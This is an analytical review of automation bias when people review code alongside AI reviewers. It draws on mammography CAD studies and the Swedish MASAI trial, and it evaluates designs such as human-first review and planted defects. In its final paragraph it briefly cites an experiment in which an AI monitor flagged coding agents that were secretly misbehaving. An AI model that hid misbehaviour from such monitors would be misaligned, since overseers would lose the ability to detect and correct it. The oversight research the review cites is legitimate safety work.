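They classed the effect of automated review on code quality and security as contested. Some practitioners reported that AI reviewers found real defects, including security flaws that spanned several files. Others said the tools caught style issues but missed serious problems such as race conditions, in which a program fails because two operations happen to run in the wrong order. A developer at WirelessCar, however, expected an AI to find race conditions that a person would be unlikely to spot in a few minutes.

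Some of this disagreement may come from differences between tools, since AI reviewers' recall on benchmarks rose sharply during 2026 and varies widely between products. Some may also come from differences between teams. Agarwal and colleagues argue that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on the reviewers' expertise and on how the team organises review. This is plausible and would fit the opposite trends in Beko's projects, but the researchers present it as a theory to test. The documents record opinions, some come from vendors, and language models may have written others.

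Practitioners agree more about code that an AI has written. In the survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 44% said they would block an AI-authored pull request if they remained uncertain about it, compared with 19% for a human-authored one. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that respondents did not reject pull requests just for being AI-authored. They were willing to spend time on a change if it was limited in scope, came with a reason and evidence beyond the automated tests, and had a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. Without these, the reviewer has to do work the author skipped.

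These answers describe what reviewers want to do, and a long queue may prevent them from doing it. Records of actual reviews should be more reliable, but they also conflict. In public GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same share as for human-written ones. They contrast this with another study, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real if projects began to require human review while the people doing it became less thorough.

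The results also depend on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Agent-written code receives more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as the author. Dissanayake's participants also checked code they had requested themselves, and they missed most of the silent defects.

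## Computer marks on mammograms

Companies seldom count the bugs that both an AI reviewer and the person using it miss. Breast cancer screening has better records, because a cancer that everyone misses often turns up later. Radiologists have also used software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms since the late 1990s, which makes screening the longest-studied case of people searching for rare, serious problems with this kind of help.

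Screening readers examine mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breasts, and decide whether to call each woman back for more tests. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, according to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008). Readers miss some cancers because they never notice the abnormality, and others because they notice it and dismiss it. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software is meant to prevent the first kind of miss by marking suspicious areas. An early evaluation of one widely studied product, R2 ImageChecker, found that it marked about 90% of cancers but made about two marks per case. At that rate, about 99% of its marks in ordinary screening would be false alarms.

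### Cancers the software left unmarked

In a British trial, R2's marks made no significant difference to readers' average performance. But the software missed few of the trial's cancers, so the results showed little about how readers respond when the software fails. To study this, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled 60 new cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Thirty had cancer, and the software had failed on 20 of these, putting no marks on nine and marking only the wrong places on 11.

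Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the marks and caught 52% of the cancers. This was so low that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without marks, and this second group caught 68%.

| Share of cases called back | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
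| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 8% | 13% |
| No cancer, no marks | 6% | 12% |

After consulting six experienced readers, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Excluding those cancers, readers caught 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it. The difference was still significant, and it looks like a large omission effect.

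However, the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the readers with marks called back fewer women in every row of the table. Even when a woman had a correctly marked cancer, their odds of calling her back were about half those of the other group, though that difference was not statistically significant. A correct mark should not make readers less likely to act on a cancer, so the group with marks may have been more reluctant to call anyone back. For unmarked cancers, their odds were about 0.3 times those of the other group, or 0.4 times without the six invisible ones, so general reluctance could explain much of that gap.

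Readers who rely on a tool may also fail to notice when it gets worse. Only ten of the 20 readers replied to a questionnaire, but four of those ten thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as in the earlier trial. It had actually missed about twice that share. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

### Looking less or dismissing more

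A missing mark could affect how people search the image. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation*, the psychologist Trafton Drew and colleagues found that people using CAD concentrated on the marked areas and spent less time searching elsewhere. Tufano and colleagues suspected the same behaviour in the experiment with 29 developers.

Missing marks could also affect how readers judge what they find. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump when the computer's cue was wrong. Alberdi and colleagues think some of their readers noticed an abnormality but dismissed it because the computer had not marked it. They found a hint of this in the British trial, where readers who were unsure about healthy women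 tended to make better decisions with the software.

A reader can reasonably find the absence of marks somewhat reassuring. Suppose that eight women in 1,000 have cancer, and that the software puts at least one mark on the images of 90% of the women with cancer and 70% of the women without it. A woman whose images have no marks then has about a third of the average risk. A reader with limited time could sensibly spend less of it on her images, but would then be less likely to catch a cancer the software missed.

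### Stronger and weaker readers

The abnormalities that software finds on mammograms can hide a drop in how well readers search. In code review, the bugs an AI reviewer finds can likewise hide a drop in how well human reviewers search. An average across readers can also combine gains for some with losses for others.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for such differences in the data from the British trial. Each of its 50 readers had judged 180 cases, 60 with cancer, both with and without the marks, so the comparison does not depend on two groups of readers being alike. The two readings were at least a week apart and in random order.

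The researchers measured each reader's skill without marks as

sensitivity + specificity − 1.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader calls back, equivalent to recall for an AI reviewer. Specificity is the share of healthy women that the reader does not call back. On the measure of skill, someone who guesses scores about 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without marks. They used a statistical model to estimate how the effect of the marks varied with skill and difficulty.

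The marks raised the 44 less skilled readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8), but lowered the six most skilled readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). The software had correctly marked most of the easier cancers but only about a quarter of the harder ones.

The small gain applied to nearly 2,000 readings and added roughly 32 correct decisions, while the large loss applied to only 89 readings and removed about 13. A team could therefore see no harm in its totals while its best readers were missing cancers they would otherwise have caught.

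The evidence for that loss is fragile. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing where the marks seemed to help or hurt. They also ranked readers by their results without marks, so the top six had probably been somewhat lucky in those sessions and would have scored lower the next time regardless of the marks. The researchers doubt that this mattered, because skill scores were not significantly correlated with sensitivity, but a *p*-value of 0.08 among 50 readers is not very reassuring. When they analyzed cancers with correct and incorrect marks separately, they found no significant change in the most skilled readers' sensitivity for either group. The study links the harm to difficult cancers but does not establish that missing marks caused it.

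Other evidence also indicates that weaker readers gain more from CAD. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (2014), CAD raised average sensitivity from 63% to 68% in the weaker of two groups of readers, while the stronger group's went from 74% to 73%.

CAD can also help people find cancers that earlier readers missed. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists judged images from 120 women, 31 of whom had developed cancer after an apparently normal screening. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, but the share of women without cancer whom they called back also rose, from 17% to 24%. Some of the gain may have come from calling back more women overall.

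The software had marked 52% of those cancers, so the radiologists must have dismissed at least 18% of the correct marks. In the study by Tufano and colleagues, developers who received a complete and correct review kept nearly all of its comments. One likely reason for the difference is that a CAD mark gives no explanation and is usually wrong, while a review comment comes with an argument.

### Wrong ratings and experience

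Newer AI systems can suggest a diagnosis as well as a place to look. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

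| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the publisher's announcement, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They resisted the wrong ratings better than the other radiologists but still gave the wrong answer more than half the time.

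Nobody rated the mammograms without the supposed AI, so these differences may reflect correct ratings raising the figures in the middle column as well as wrong ratings lowering those on the right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) adds that the results do not transfer directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. A radiologist who has used a real system for months will have some idea of where it fails.

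Smaller studies found a similar pattern. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. False AI findings reduced the share of cases called unremarkable from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers, but the share stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists chose the right next step for 84% of breast cases when the AI's estimate was right and 67% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell most among those early in their training.

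Experience protected people in these studies, whereas Povyakalo and colleagues found the largest loss among the most skilled readers. These findings can both be true because the errors are different. Experts are better placed to reject a wrong rating because they know enough to see that it is wrong. When a mark is missing, the reader has nothing to reject, and experts have more to lose from searching less. A reader who would find 40% of the hard cancers unaided can lose up to 40 percentage points, while one who would find 5% can lose at most five.

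By the same reasoning, senior programmers could be the best at rejecting an AI reviewer's false comments, but their performance could still suffer the most when it misses a serious bug. No experiment on code review has tested this.

### Before the marks or alongside them

Radiologists use such software in one of two ways. With a "second reader", they examine the images before switching on the marks, as in human-first code review. With a "concurrent reader", the marks are visible from the start, as in AI-first code review. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide to chest imaging, reports that most commercial products are approved for one of these two uses.

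The guide covers studies that compared the two orders in searches for small lumps on chest scans. Several found that concurrent marks saved time, with "minimally poorer performance". But the evidence is limited and mixed, and many of the studies tested only one task. An overall score can also fail to show a drop in what readers find for themselves. The studies therefore support a modest advantage for looking first, although it takes somewhat longer, and they involved a different kind of image and a different search from mammography.

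Telling people to look for themselves before checking the computer's marks may not be enough. Alberdi's readers were told to do this, but they recorded only one decision, on a printout that already showed the marks, so nothing committed them to what they had found on their own.

AI can also influence how radiologists work before they look at an image. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes software that labelled some examinations "normal" in the list of cases waiting to be read. Some radiologists read all the examinations labelled "normal" in the AI-supported viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. They did this partly because colleagues could compare notes more easily in the same viewer.

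### The Swedish trial

The best evidence in favour of AI in screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening by two radiologists without AI. The AI marked suspicious findings, but it also scored each examination for risk from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* (2026).

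AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* (2026). If the 44% refers to the number of readings, only about one examination in eight had two readers.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers over the next two years. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one is due.

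| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and they succeeded. They did not show that it reduces interval cancers, although AusDoc's headline suggests it does.

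The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), but the rise in cancers found at screening was not matched by an equal fall in those that escaped it. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, an increase of 76, while only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Some of the other additional cancers might never have caused harm. Some may have been cancers that the next screening would have found, though finding a cancer earlier can still help the patient.

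The results do not rule out automation bias. MASAI compared two complete ways of organising screening, so it cannot separate the effect of the marks on a radiologist's search from the effects of the AI's own detections and of using the AI to decide how many radiologists read each image. Radiologists could have become worse at finding what the AI missed while the AI's detections more than offset the loss. The trial does show that any such loss did not make AI-supported screening clearly worse than reading by two unaided radiologists, even though only one radiologist read most of the AI-supported examinations. That overall result matters more to patients than whether radiologists searched as hard as before.

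The MASAI trial is also a better test than most companies have run on code review. It assigned women at random before the AI sorted them, so the two groups should have had similar risks. Meta's RADAR likewise uses predicted risk to decide how much human attention a code change needs, but Meta compared the changes RADAR reviewed with riskier changes it didn't review.

### From mammograms to code

Mammography is most relevant to searching for rare functional defects in code that an AI reviewer has not commented on. Both tasks involve long runs of harmless material, where the lack of a mark can look like evidence that nothing is wrong. However, pull requests contain bugs far more often than mammograms contain cancer, so human reviewers get more practice at finding them.

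A screening reader is also looking mainly for cancer, and CAD marks only possible signs of it. An AI code reviewer also comments on naming and documentation, and these comments compete with its bug reports for attention. Developers can spend their time on correct but minor comments, a distraction that the mammography studies did not test. On the other hand, a comment about one unusual bug can remind a reviewer to look for similar ones, as Spadini and colleagues found with null parameters. A mark on a mammogram is less likely to have this effect.

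The effect on judgement may be weaker in code review. A radiologist who sees something ambiguous has to weigh a possible cancer against the worry and further tests that a false alarm would cause. A programmer can easily ask the author a question, and so has less reason to dismiss a doubt just because the AI flagged nothing.

Screening programmes can check later for cancers they missed, but code review mostly lacks an equivalent check for bugs. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) points out that even in a randomised trial, researchers cannot identify a missed cancer until it shows up on a later scan or causes symptoms. MASAI could still count those cancers over a fixed two-year period. The closest equivalent in code is a bug that someone reports after the merge, like half of the open-source bugs in CRBugBench. But many bugs are never reported,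 and a team may rewrite the code before anyone notices them.

A reviewer who doubts an AI's comment can often run the code and check within minutes, while a radiologist may have to call the woman back. Commission errors are therefore easier to avoid in code review than in mammography. Running the code helps less with omissions, because the reviewer first has to think of the input that would expose the bug. Dissanayake's participants could run the agent's code as often as they liked, but most of those who missed a silent defect had never tested the case that would have revealed it.

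## Designs to counter over-reliance

If AI comments make reviewers search less, a team can change when reviewers see the comments, what the comments contain, or which code they spend their time on. Researchers and companies have proposed many such designs but tested very few on people reviewing code with an AI reviewer, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks.

| Design | Problem it targets | Evidence from people reviewing code |
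|---|---|---|
| Human-first review | People search less after seeing the AI's comments | None |
| Fewer, ranked comments | Minor comments crowd out serious ones | None, only tests of AI reviewers by themselves |
| Evidence with each comment | People accept wrong comments because checking takes effort | No controlled experiment |
| Warnings | People trust bad advice | None, but one experiment on writing code |
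| Instructions and checklists | People forget to look for a kind of issue | Yes, but without an AI reviewer |
| Maps of what the AI checked | Code without comments looks safe | None |
| Planted defects | People stop expecting to find anything | None |
| Human time assigned by risk | Reviewers have too much to read | Companies do it, but without a controlled comparison |

### Reviewing before seeing the AI's comments

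In *Deep Learning based Code Reviews*, Tufano and colleagues suggested showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they had submitted their own, but did not test this. A review tool could hide the AI's comments until the reviewer submits a list of findings or reports finding none. The reviewer would then read the AI's comments and add any that seemed right.

This human-first arrangement resembles the formal inspections of the 1970s, in which inspectors prepared alone before they met. In a later study described in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Votta found that inspectors identified most defects during this preparation rather than in the meeting.

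The best experimental evidence comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). In *To Trust or to Think*, they tested "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt a quick judgement and make people think about the decision. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the most important ingredient and suggested replacing a less important one, much as an AI reviewer might report a minor issue and overlook a serious one.

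Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they chose first and could then revise their choice, had to click to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. Another group had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
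| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered some, but less than half, of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong suggestions. They did not improve accuracy overall, because people also seem to have followed fewer correct suggestions. Judging by the averages, participants using the forcing designs were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% when they saw its suggestion immediately. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a short delay.

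People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64) and liked them slightly less, though the difference in liking was not statistically significant. People handled the AI's mistakes best in the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chose a review tool based on its developers' preferences could therefore pick the one that leads to more over-reliance. Most developers at WirelessCar did prefer to have the AI's review upfront.

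Human-first review might protect people better in code review than it did in the food task. Participants in that task could give only one answer, so following the AI meant abandoning their own. A code reviewer can add the AI's findings to their own without removing any, provided that the tool has already recorded the reviewer's list. But reviewers who know that an AI will check the code after them may search less from the start, and a reviewer in a hurry could submit an empty list to unlock the AI's comments.

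As of December 2026, nobody seems to have tested human-first review with programmers. The closest substitute is the radiology studies, which found a modest advantage to looking first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running coding agents, recommends a forcing step when a developer accepts code. It notes that its rule for when to require the step is based on a study of 20 programmers using suggestions, and may not apply to whole changes by autonomous agents.

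Lighter kinds of friction have no better support. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) proposes a delay before developers can accept code and explicit confirmation before they integrate it, but does not test either. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cautions that overly disruptive friction can increase mental load and reduce performance.

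### An illustration: one bug reviewed both ways

The following example and its numbers are hypothetical. A developer at a company that sells accounting software to businesses opens a 400-line pull request that lets customers download their invoices as PDFs. The code has three minor issues: a misleading variable name, a duplicated date-formatting function, and an outdated comment.

The pull request also has a serious authorisation bug. The new code checks that the user has logged in, then calls "loadInvoice" with the invoice number from the web address. That function, which is in a file the pull request does not change, returns any invoice to any caller. Other pages separately check that the invoice belongs to the user's company, but the new page does not. A customer can therefore download another company's invoices by changing the number in the address. The tests pass because the test user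 downloads only their own invoices.

Bugs spread across different parts of the code are hard to find without AI too. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which reviewers with a larger working memory were better at finding them. Reviewers did worse on larger and more complex changes.

In AI-first review, the reviewer opens the pull request and sees three comments, one for each minor issue. She confirms that the variable name is misleading, the function is duplicated and the code comment is outdated. After 15 minutes she has three correct findings, which look like a respectable review. She skims the download code, sees the login check, and approves the change once the author has fixed the three issues.

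In human-first review, she sees no AI comments at first and has to work out what the change does. She follows a request from the web address to the finished PDF and notices two of the minor issues on the way. If she asks herself who may download a given invoice, she opens "loadInvoice" and discovers that nothing checks the owner. She then submits her findings, sees the AI's three comments and adds the one she had missed. But she may never ask that question, in which case she misses the bug anyway, after a longer review.

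Suppose reviewers searching on their own find 40% of such bugs, whether or not the tool would catch them. Suppose also that when they can already see the tool's comments, they accept every correct one but find only 25% of the bugs the tool misses. The chance that reviewer and tool together catch such a bug then depends on the tool's recall.

| Tool's recall for such bugs | AI-first review | Human-first review |
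|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.5% | 46% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 70% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 94% |

In the notation used earlier, the gain from human-first review is (1 − *r*)(*p* − *q*). It is largest when the tool misses many bugs and its comments make people search much less. A team whose tool misses few bugs has less to gain from hiding the comments, even if its reviewers have become much worse at searching.

The company could also show the AI's comments to the author before asking anyone to review the code. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues suggest using AI this way to catch simple issues early. The reviewer would then open a change without the three minor issues and without comments drawing her attention to particular lines. She might still search less because she assumed that the AI had found everything important.

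### Fewer comments, ranked by severity

An AI reviewer can find a serious bug and still fail to help if its comment is the ninth in a list of mostly minor ones. One remedy is to have the tool search widely, rank its findings by severity and show only the most serious. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested the first two steps on CRBugBench. The researchers replaced a prompt asking for only important findings with one asking for comprehensive findings. The agents still had to rank what they found.

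Claude Opus 4.8 benefited most. Its recall within the top five rose by 5.8 percentage points at about 10% more cost, probably because the original prompt had made it discard some real bugs before ranking. Opus 5's recall within the top five did not improve, going from 71.9% to 71.2%, while its lists grew from about six findings to ten. A team that used the revised prompt with Opus 5 would give its reviewers more to read without improving the top five.

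The benchmark also suggests what a shorter list would miss. With the original prompt, Opus 5 found the following shares of the known bugs, averaged over those people had caught before the merge and those they had missed.

| Findings shown to the reviewer | Known bugs among them |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 42% |
| Top 3 | 63% |
| Top 5 | 72% |
| Top 10 | 77% |

Going from one finding to three adds 21 points, while going from five to ten adds only five. These figures apply to human reviewers only if they recognise the real bug whenever it is on the list. If readers of a ten-item list dismiss about a fifth more of its correct findings than readers of a three-item list do, the longer list has no advantage. CRBugBench had no human readers, so it did not measure how many correct findings they would dismiss.

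A short list might also affect how hard the reviewer searches. Three comments take less time to process than ten, which leaves more time for the rest of the code. But a reviewer who sees three serious findings may conclude that the AI found only three problems, or that the code has only three. In the invoice example, a tool that hid comments below a certain severity would show none, which could be more reassuring than three remarks about names and formatting.

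The tool could show how many findings it has hidden and let the reviewer open them. This would correct a false impression about the list, but it would not reveal bugs the tool missed.

### Evidence that is quick to check

A reviewer can accept or dismiss an AI's comment without checking it, and a long explanation does not necessarily help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people will often accept the AI's answer.

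They tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it suggested. Others also saw its route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who checked the route could see the mistake.

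The highlighted route did not clearly reduce over-reliance in small and medium mazes. It did in the largest, 50 squares by 50, because following a line was much easier than solving the maze. Written directions did not help at any size. In a further test with only 15 people, the part of the route after an illegal move through a wall appeared in blue, and no participant followed a wrong suggestion.

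For code review, the closest equivalent to the blue line is a test that fails because of the bug, or an execution trace, a step-by-step record of what the program did. If the AI had found the invoice bug, it could have attached a test that logs in as one company and downloads another's invoice. The reviewer could run it in a minute. A paragraph about weaknesses in the access rules would be more like the written directions, because she would have to trace the code herself to check it.

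The comparison with mazes is limited because a route through a wall is clearly wrong, while a test can fail because it checks for behaviour the program was never supposed to have. Most of the unjustified rejections that Shen, Zhang and Wang found described real defects that were also in the official fix. Running the code would have confirmed the behaviour but not shown whether the author had to change it. Programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues also accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw, so they may accept a faulty test as readily as a faulty comment.

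Field data provide some indirect support for concrete comments. Sun and colleagues found that developers on GitHub were more likely to act on comments that were short, contained code and referred to specific lines. However, a ready-made change may just be easier to accept, so the finding does not show that the developers had checked the comments.

Extra material also takes time to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports two randomised trials at Meta of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into suggested code changes. Reviewers who could see these changes took longer because they felt responsible for checking them. In the second trial, Meta showed the suggestions to code authors but collapsed them for reviewers, and the slowdown disappeared. The trials measured safety by review time, so they do not show whether either version affected how many bugs people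 caught.

Even perfect evidence mainly prevents commission errors and the dismissal of correct comments. If the AI misses the invoice bug, it has no test to attach. Reviewers might use the time they save to search the rest of the code, or a series of well-supported comments might convince them that they do not need to.

### Warnings, instructions and checklists

A warning takes much less effort to add than a failing test. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, studied 76 freelance developers asked to write code for storing passwords. In three of the four conditions, the developers had an assistant resembling ChatGPT that suggested MD5, an outdated method that lets attackers who steal the stored data guess passwords quickly. The researchers tried warnings about insecure AI suggestions, prompts to think about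 security, and official guidelines.

These measures made developers more aware of security, but 32% of those notified about the insecure suggestions still accepted a weak method because they mistakenly considered it secure. Many of them were confident in their choice. Biolo and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that warnings do not overcome over-reliance. The experiment supports this claim if it means that warnings are not enough. The 32% figure alone does not show whether warnings had any effect, because that depends on how many developers accepted the same advice without a warning.

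The maze studies suggest that warnings may do too little because they give people a reason to check without making checking easier. A developer who does not know what is wrong with MD5 still has to find out. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people over-relied less in the mazes when the bonus for each correct answer was 50 cents rather than one cent. But Beck and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a bonus in their experiment on company reports, so motivation may help only when people can recognise the mistake.

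Telling people what to look for has better support. *Less is More* (2022) reports an experiment on code review without AI, in which developers found vulnerabilities more often when told to focus on security. Adding a security checklist did not help further, even one tailored to the code change. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, also found that explicit security instructions made developers who used AI assistants more likely to store passwords securely.

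The result for checklists was surprising, because earlier studies had found that reviewers caught more issues with a checklist than without a set method. Checklists and instructions may both work by reminding people of a kind of issue they would otherwise forget, which would explain why a checklist adds little once an instruction has reminded them. This fits the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which a single comment about a null parameter greatly increased the chance that reviewers would find another one.

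A checklist can also make a review feel finished. Liu and Gao saw something similar in a preliminary test of an AI model on 30 pairs of functions, each pair made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The model classified 11 pairs correctly when given facts from a program analyser, but only five or six when given the same facts as a checklist. After working through the items, it classified more functions as safe. The test was small and people may react differently, but a reviewer who has ticked every box could make the same mistake.

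In the invoice example, a general warning that "AI can miss bugs" would probably help little. An instruction to check who can reach each new page would direct the reviewer to the right question without requiring the AI to know the answer. Adding it takes almost no effort, but reviewers may stop reading it if it appears on every pull request. It may also draw attention away from other kinds of bug. No experiment has tested such instructions on people who already have an AI's comments.

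### Pointing people to what the AI may have missed

The tool could also show what it did not examine, so that people do not mistake a lack of comments for a clean result. It could mark the files it never opened, the tests it could not run and the assumptions it did not verify. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* recommends research on tools that highlight high-risk code and the parts the AI is least certain about.

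The simplest version, a map of unopened files, would not help much. In the CRBugBench runs by six leading models, the agents missed the known bug 43.8% of the time but failed to open the file containing it only 4.4% of the time. At best, the map would have pointed to the right file for one miss in ten.

A map of files without AI comments would be better but still misleading, because a comment on a file is poor evidence that the AI has understood the rest of it. About 55% of the bugs that the agents missed were in files where the agent had reported something else, so reviewers who went only to uncommented files would have overlooked them.

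A list of the AI's assumptions might be more useful. In the invoice example, the AI could report that it had assumed "loadInvoice" checks the owner, and the reviewer could open the function and see that it does not. But the AI would have to recognise that it had made this assumption, and the models that Liu and Gao studied often accepted false assurances. Checking each claim against the code in a separate step made one model more accurate when the assurances were false, but a second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant. A review tool could add such a step and show the reviewer only the claims it could not confirm.

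Teams can also direct reviewers' attention by changing the order of the files. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, people found a corner-case bug more often when its file came first. Putting files with access rules or payment calculations first would take little effort, and unlike most designs considered here, it draws on a controlled experiment with people reviewing code, but some other file then has to come last. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* describes one experiment in which reordering did no apparent harm. Reviewers who read the tests before the program found more defects in the tests and the same proportion in the program.

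### Planted defects

Airport security screeners rarely see a weapon, which makes it hard to stay alert. Many airports therefore use software that inserts images of weapons into some X-rays of bags and tells screeners whether they spotted them. A code review tool could likewise insert a known bug into some pull requests, record whether the reviewer finds it, and remove it before the merge.

The closest evidence from programming is an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants resolved more silent defects after learning which ones they had missed. But if the extra alertness after a visible failure is as brief as it seemed in that experiment, planting a defect every few months would do little to keep reviewers alert.

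Planted defects could still be useful for measuring how often reviewers catch defects. To estimate a detection rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, a team would need about 96 of them. A team that handles 200 pull requests a week and plants a defect in one out of 50 would need 24 weeks. The result would describe only the team as a whole, because each reviewer would see too few planted defects for a reliable individual score.

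Planting bugs in code under review has drawbacks. Reviewers would spend time on artificial problems, and authors might resent having bugs added to their code. A mistake in removing the planted bugs could leave one in the finished product. Reviewers could also learn to recognise planted bugs without getting better at finding real ones.

Withholding real findings would avoid most of these problems. The tool could occasionally hide a finding that someone has already verified, check whether the reviewer reports the bug, and reveal the finding before the merge. The company would learn how often its reviewers find bugs that the AI has not marked, without adding any bugs to the code. The estimate might be too optimistic, though, because bugs that the AI can find may be easier for people to find than the ones it misses.

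### Spending human time where the risk is

All these designs take reviewers' time, so teams with long review queues cannot use them everywhere. In the invoice example, with a tool that finds half of such bugs, human-first review catches 7.5 percentage points more of them than AI-first review. If it takes ten minutes longer per pull request and one pull request in 50 contains such a bug, the team spends about 111 extra hours for each additional bug it catches. If the team uses human-first review only for changes to access rules, and one in ten of those contains such a bug, the extra time falls to about 22 hours per additional bug. For these same changes, it rises back to about 111 hours if the tool finds 90% of such bugs.

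Whether this is worthwhile depends on the damage. Spending 22 hours may be justified for a leak of customers' invoices, but even one hour may be too much for a misaligned button.

CRBugBench recommends matching review effort to the complexity of the change. Small, uniform changes would get a cheaper AI review, while large, mixed changes would get a stronger model and careful human review. The paper also suggests splitting unrelated changes into separate pull requests, because it found that agents miss more bugs in large and mixed changes. It supports merging without human review only when a change is narrow and a mistake would do little harm.

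Complexity is an imperfect guide to harm, since deleting a single line can remove an access check. Teams could also consider how much a change depends on knowledge that the AI lacks. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 32% of developers reported incorrect AI feedback caused by missing project knowledge that nobody had written down, and 28% reported errors that came from code or documentation outside the pull request. The function in the invoice example is also outside the pull request, and that is a good reason to give the change more human attention despite its ordinary length.

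In the example that Meta's researchers gave for their risk model, an hour spent reviewing the flagged changes would prevent about 13 times as many incidents as an hour spent on the rest, if people review both groups equally well and at the same pace. But the model still classifies 40% of the incident-causing changes as safe.

There is no controlled evidence from code review here either. The Swedish screening trial showed that assigning radiologists by risk can work in another field. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which people examined only the cases an AI monitor had flagged. This added about 15% to the share of misbehaviour caught, with false alarms held at 1%. However, the task was to catch agents that were secretly misbehaving, not to find ordinary bugs in pull requests.

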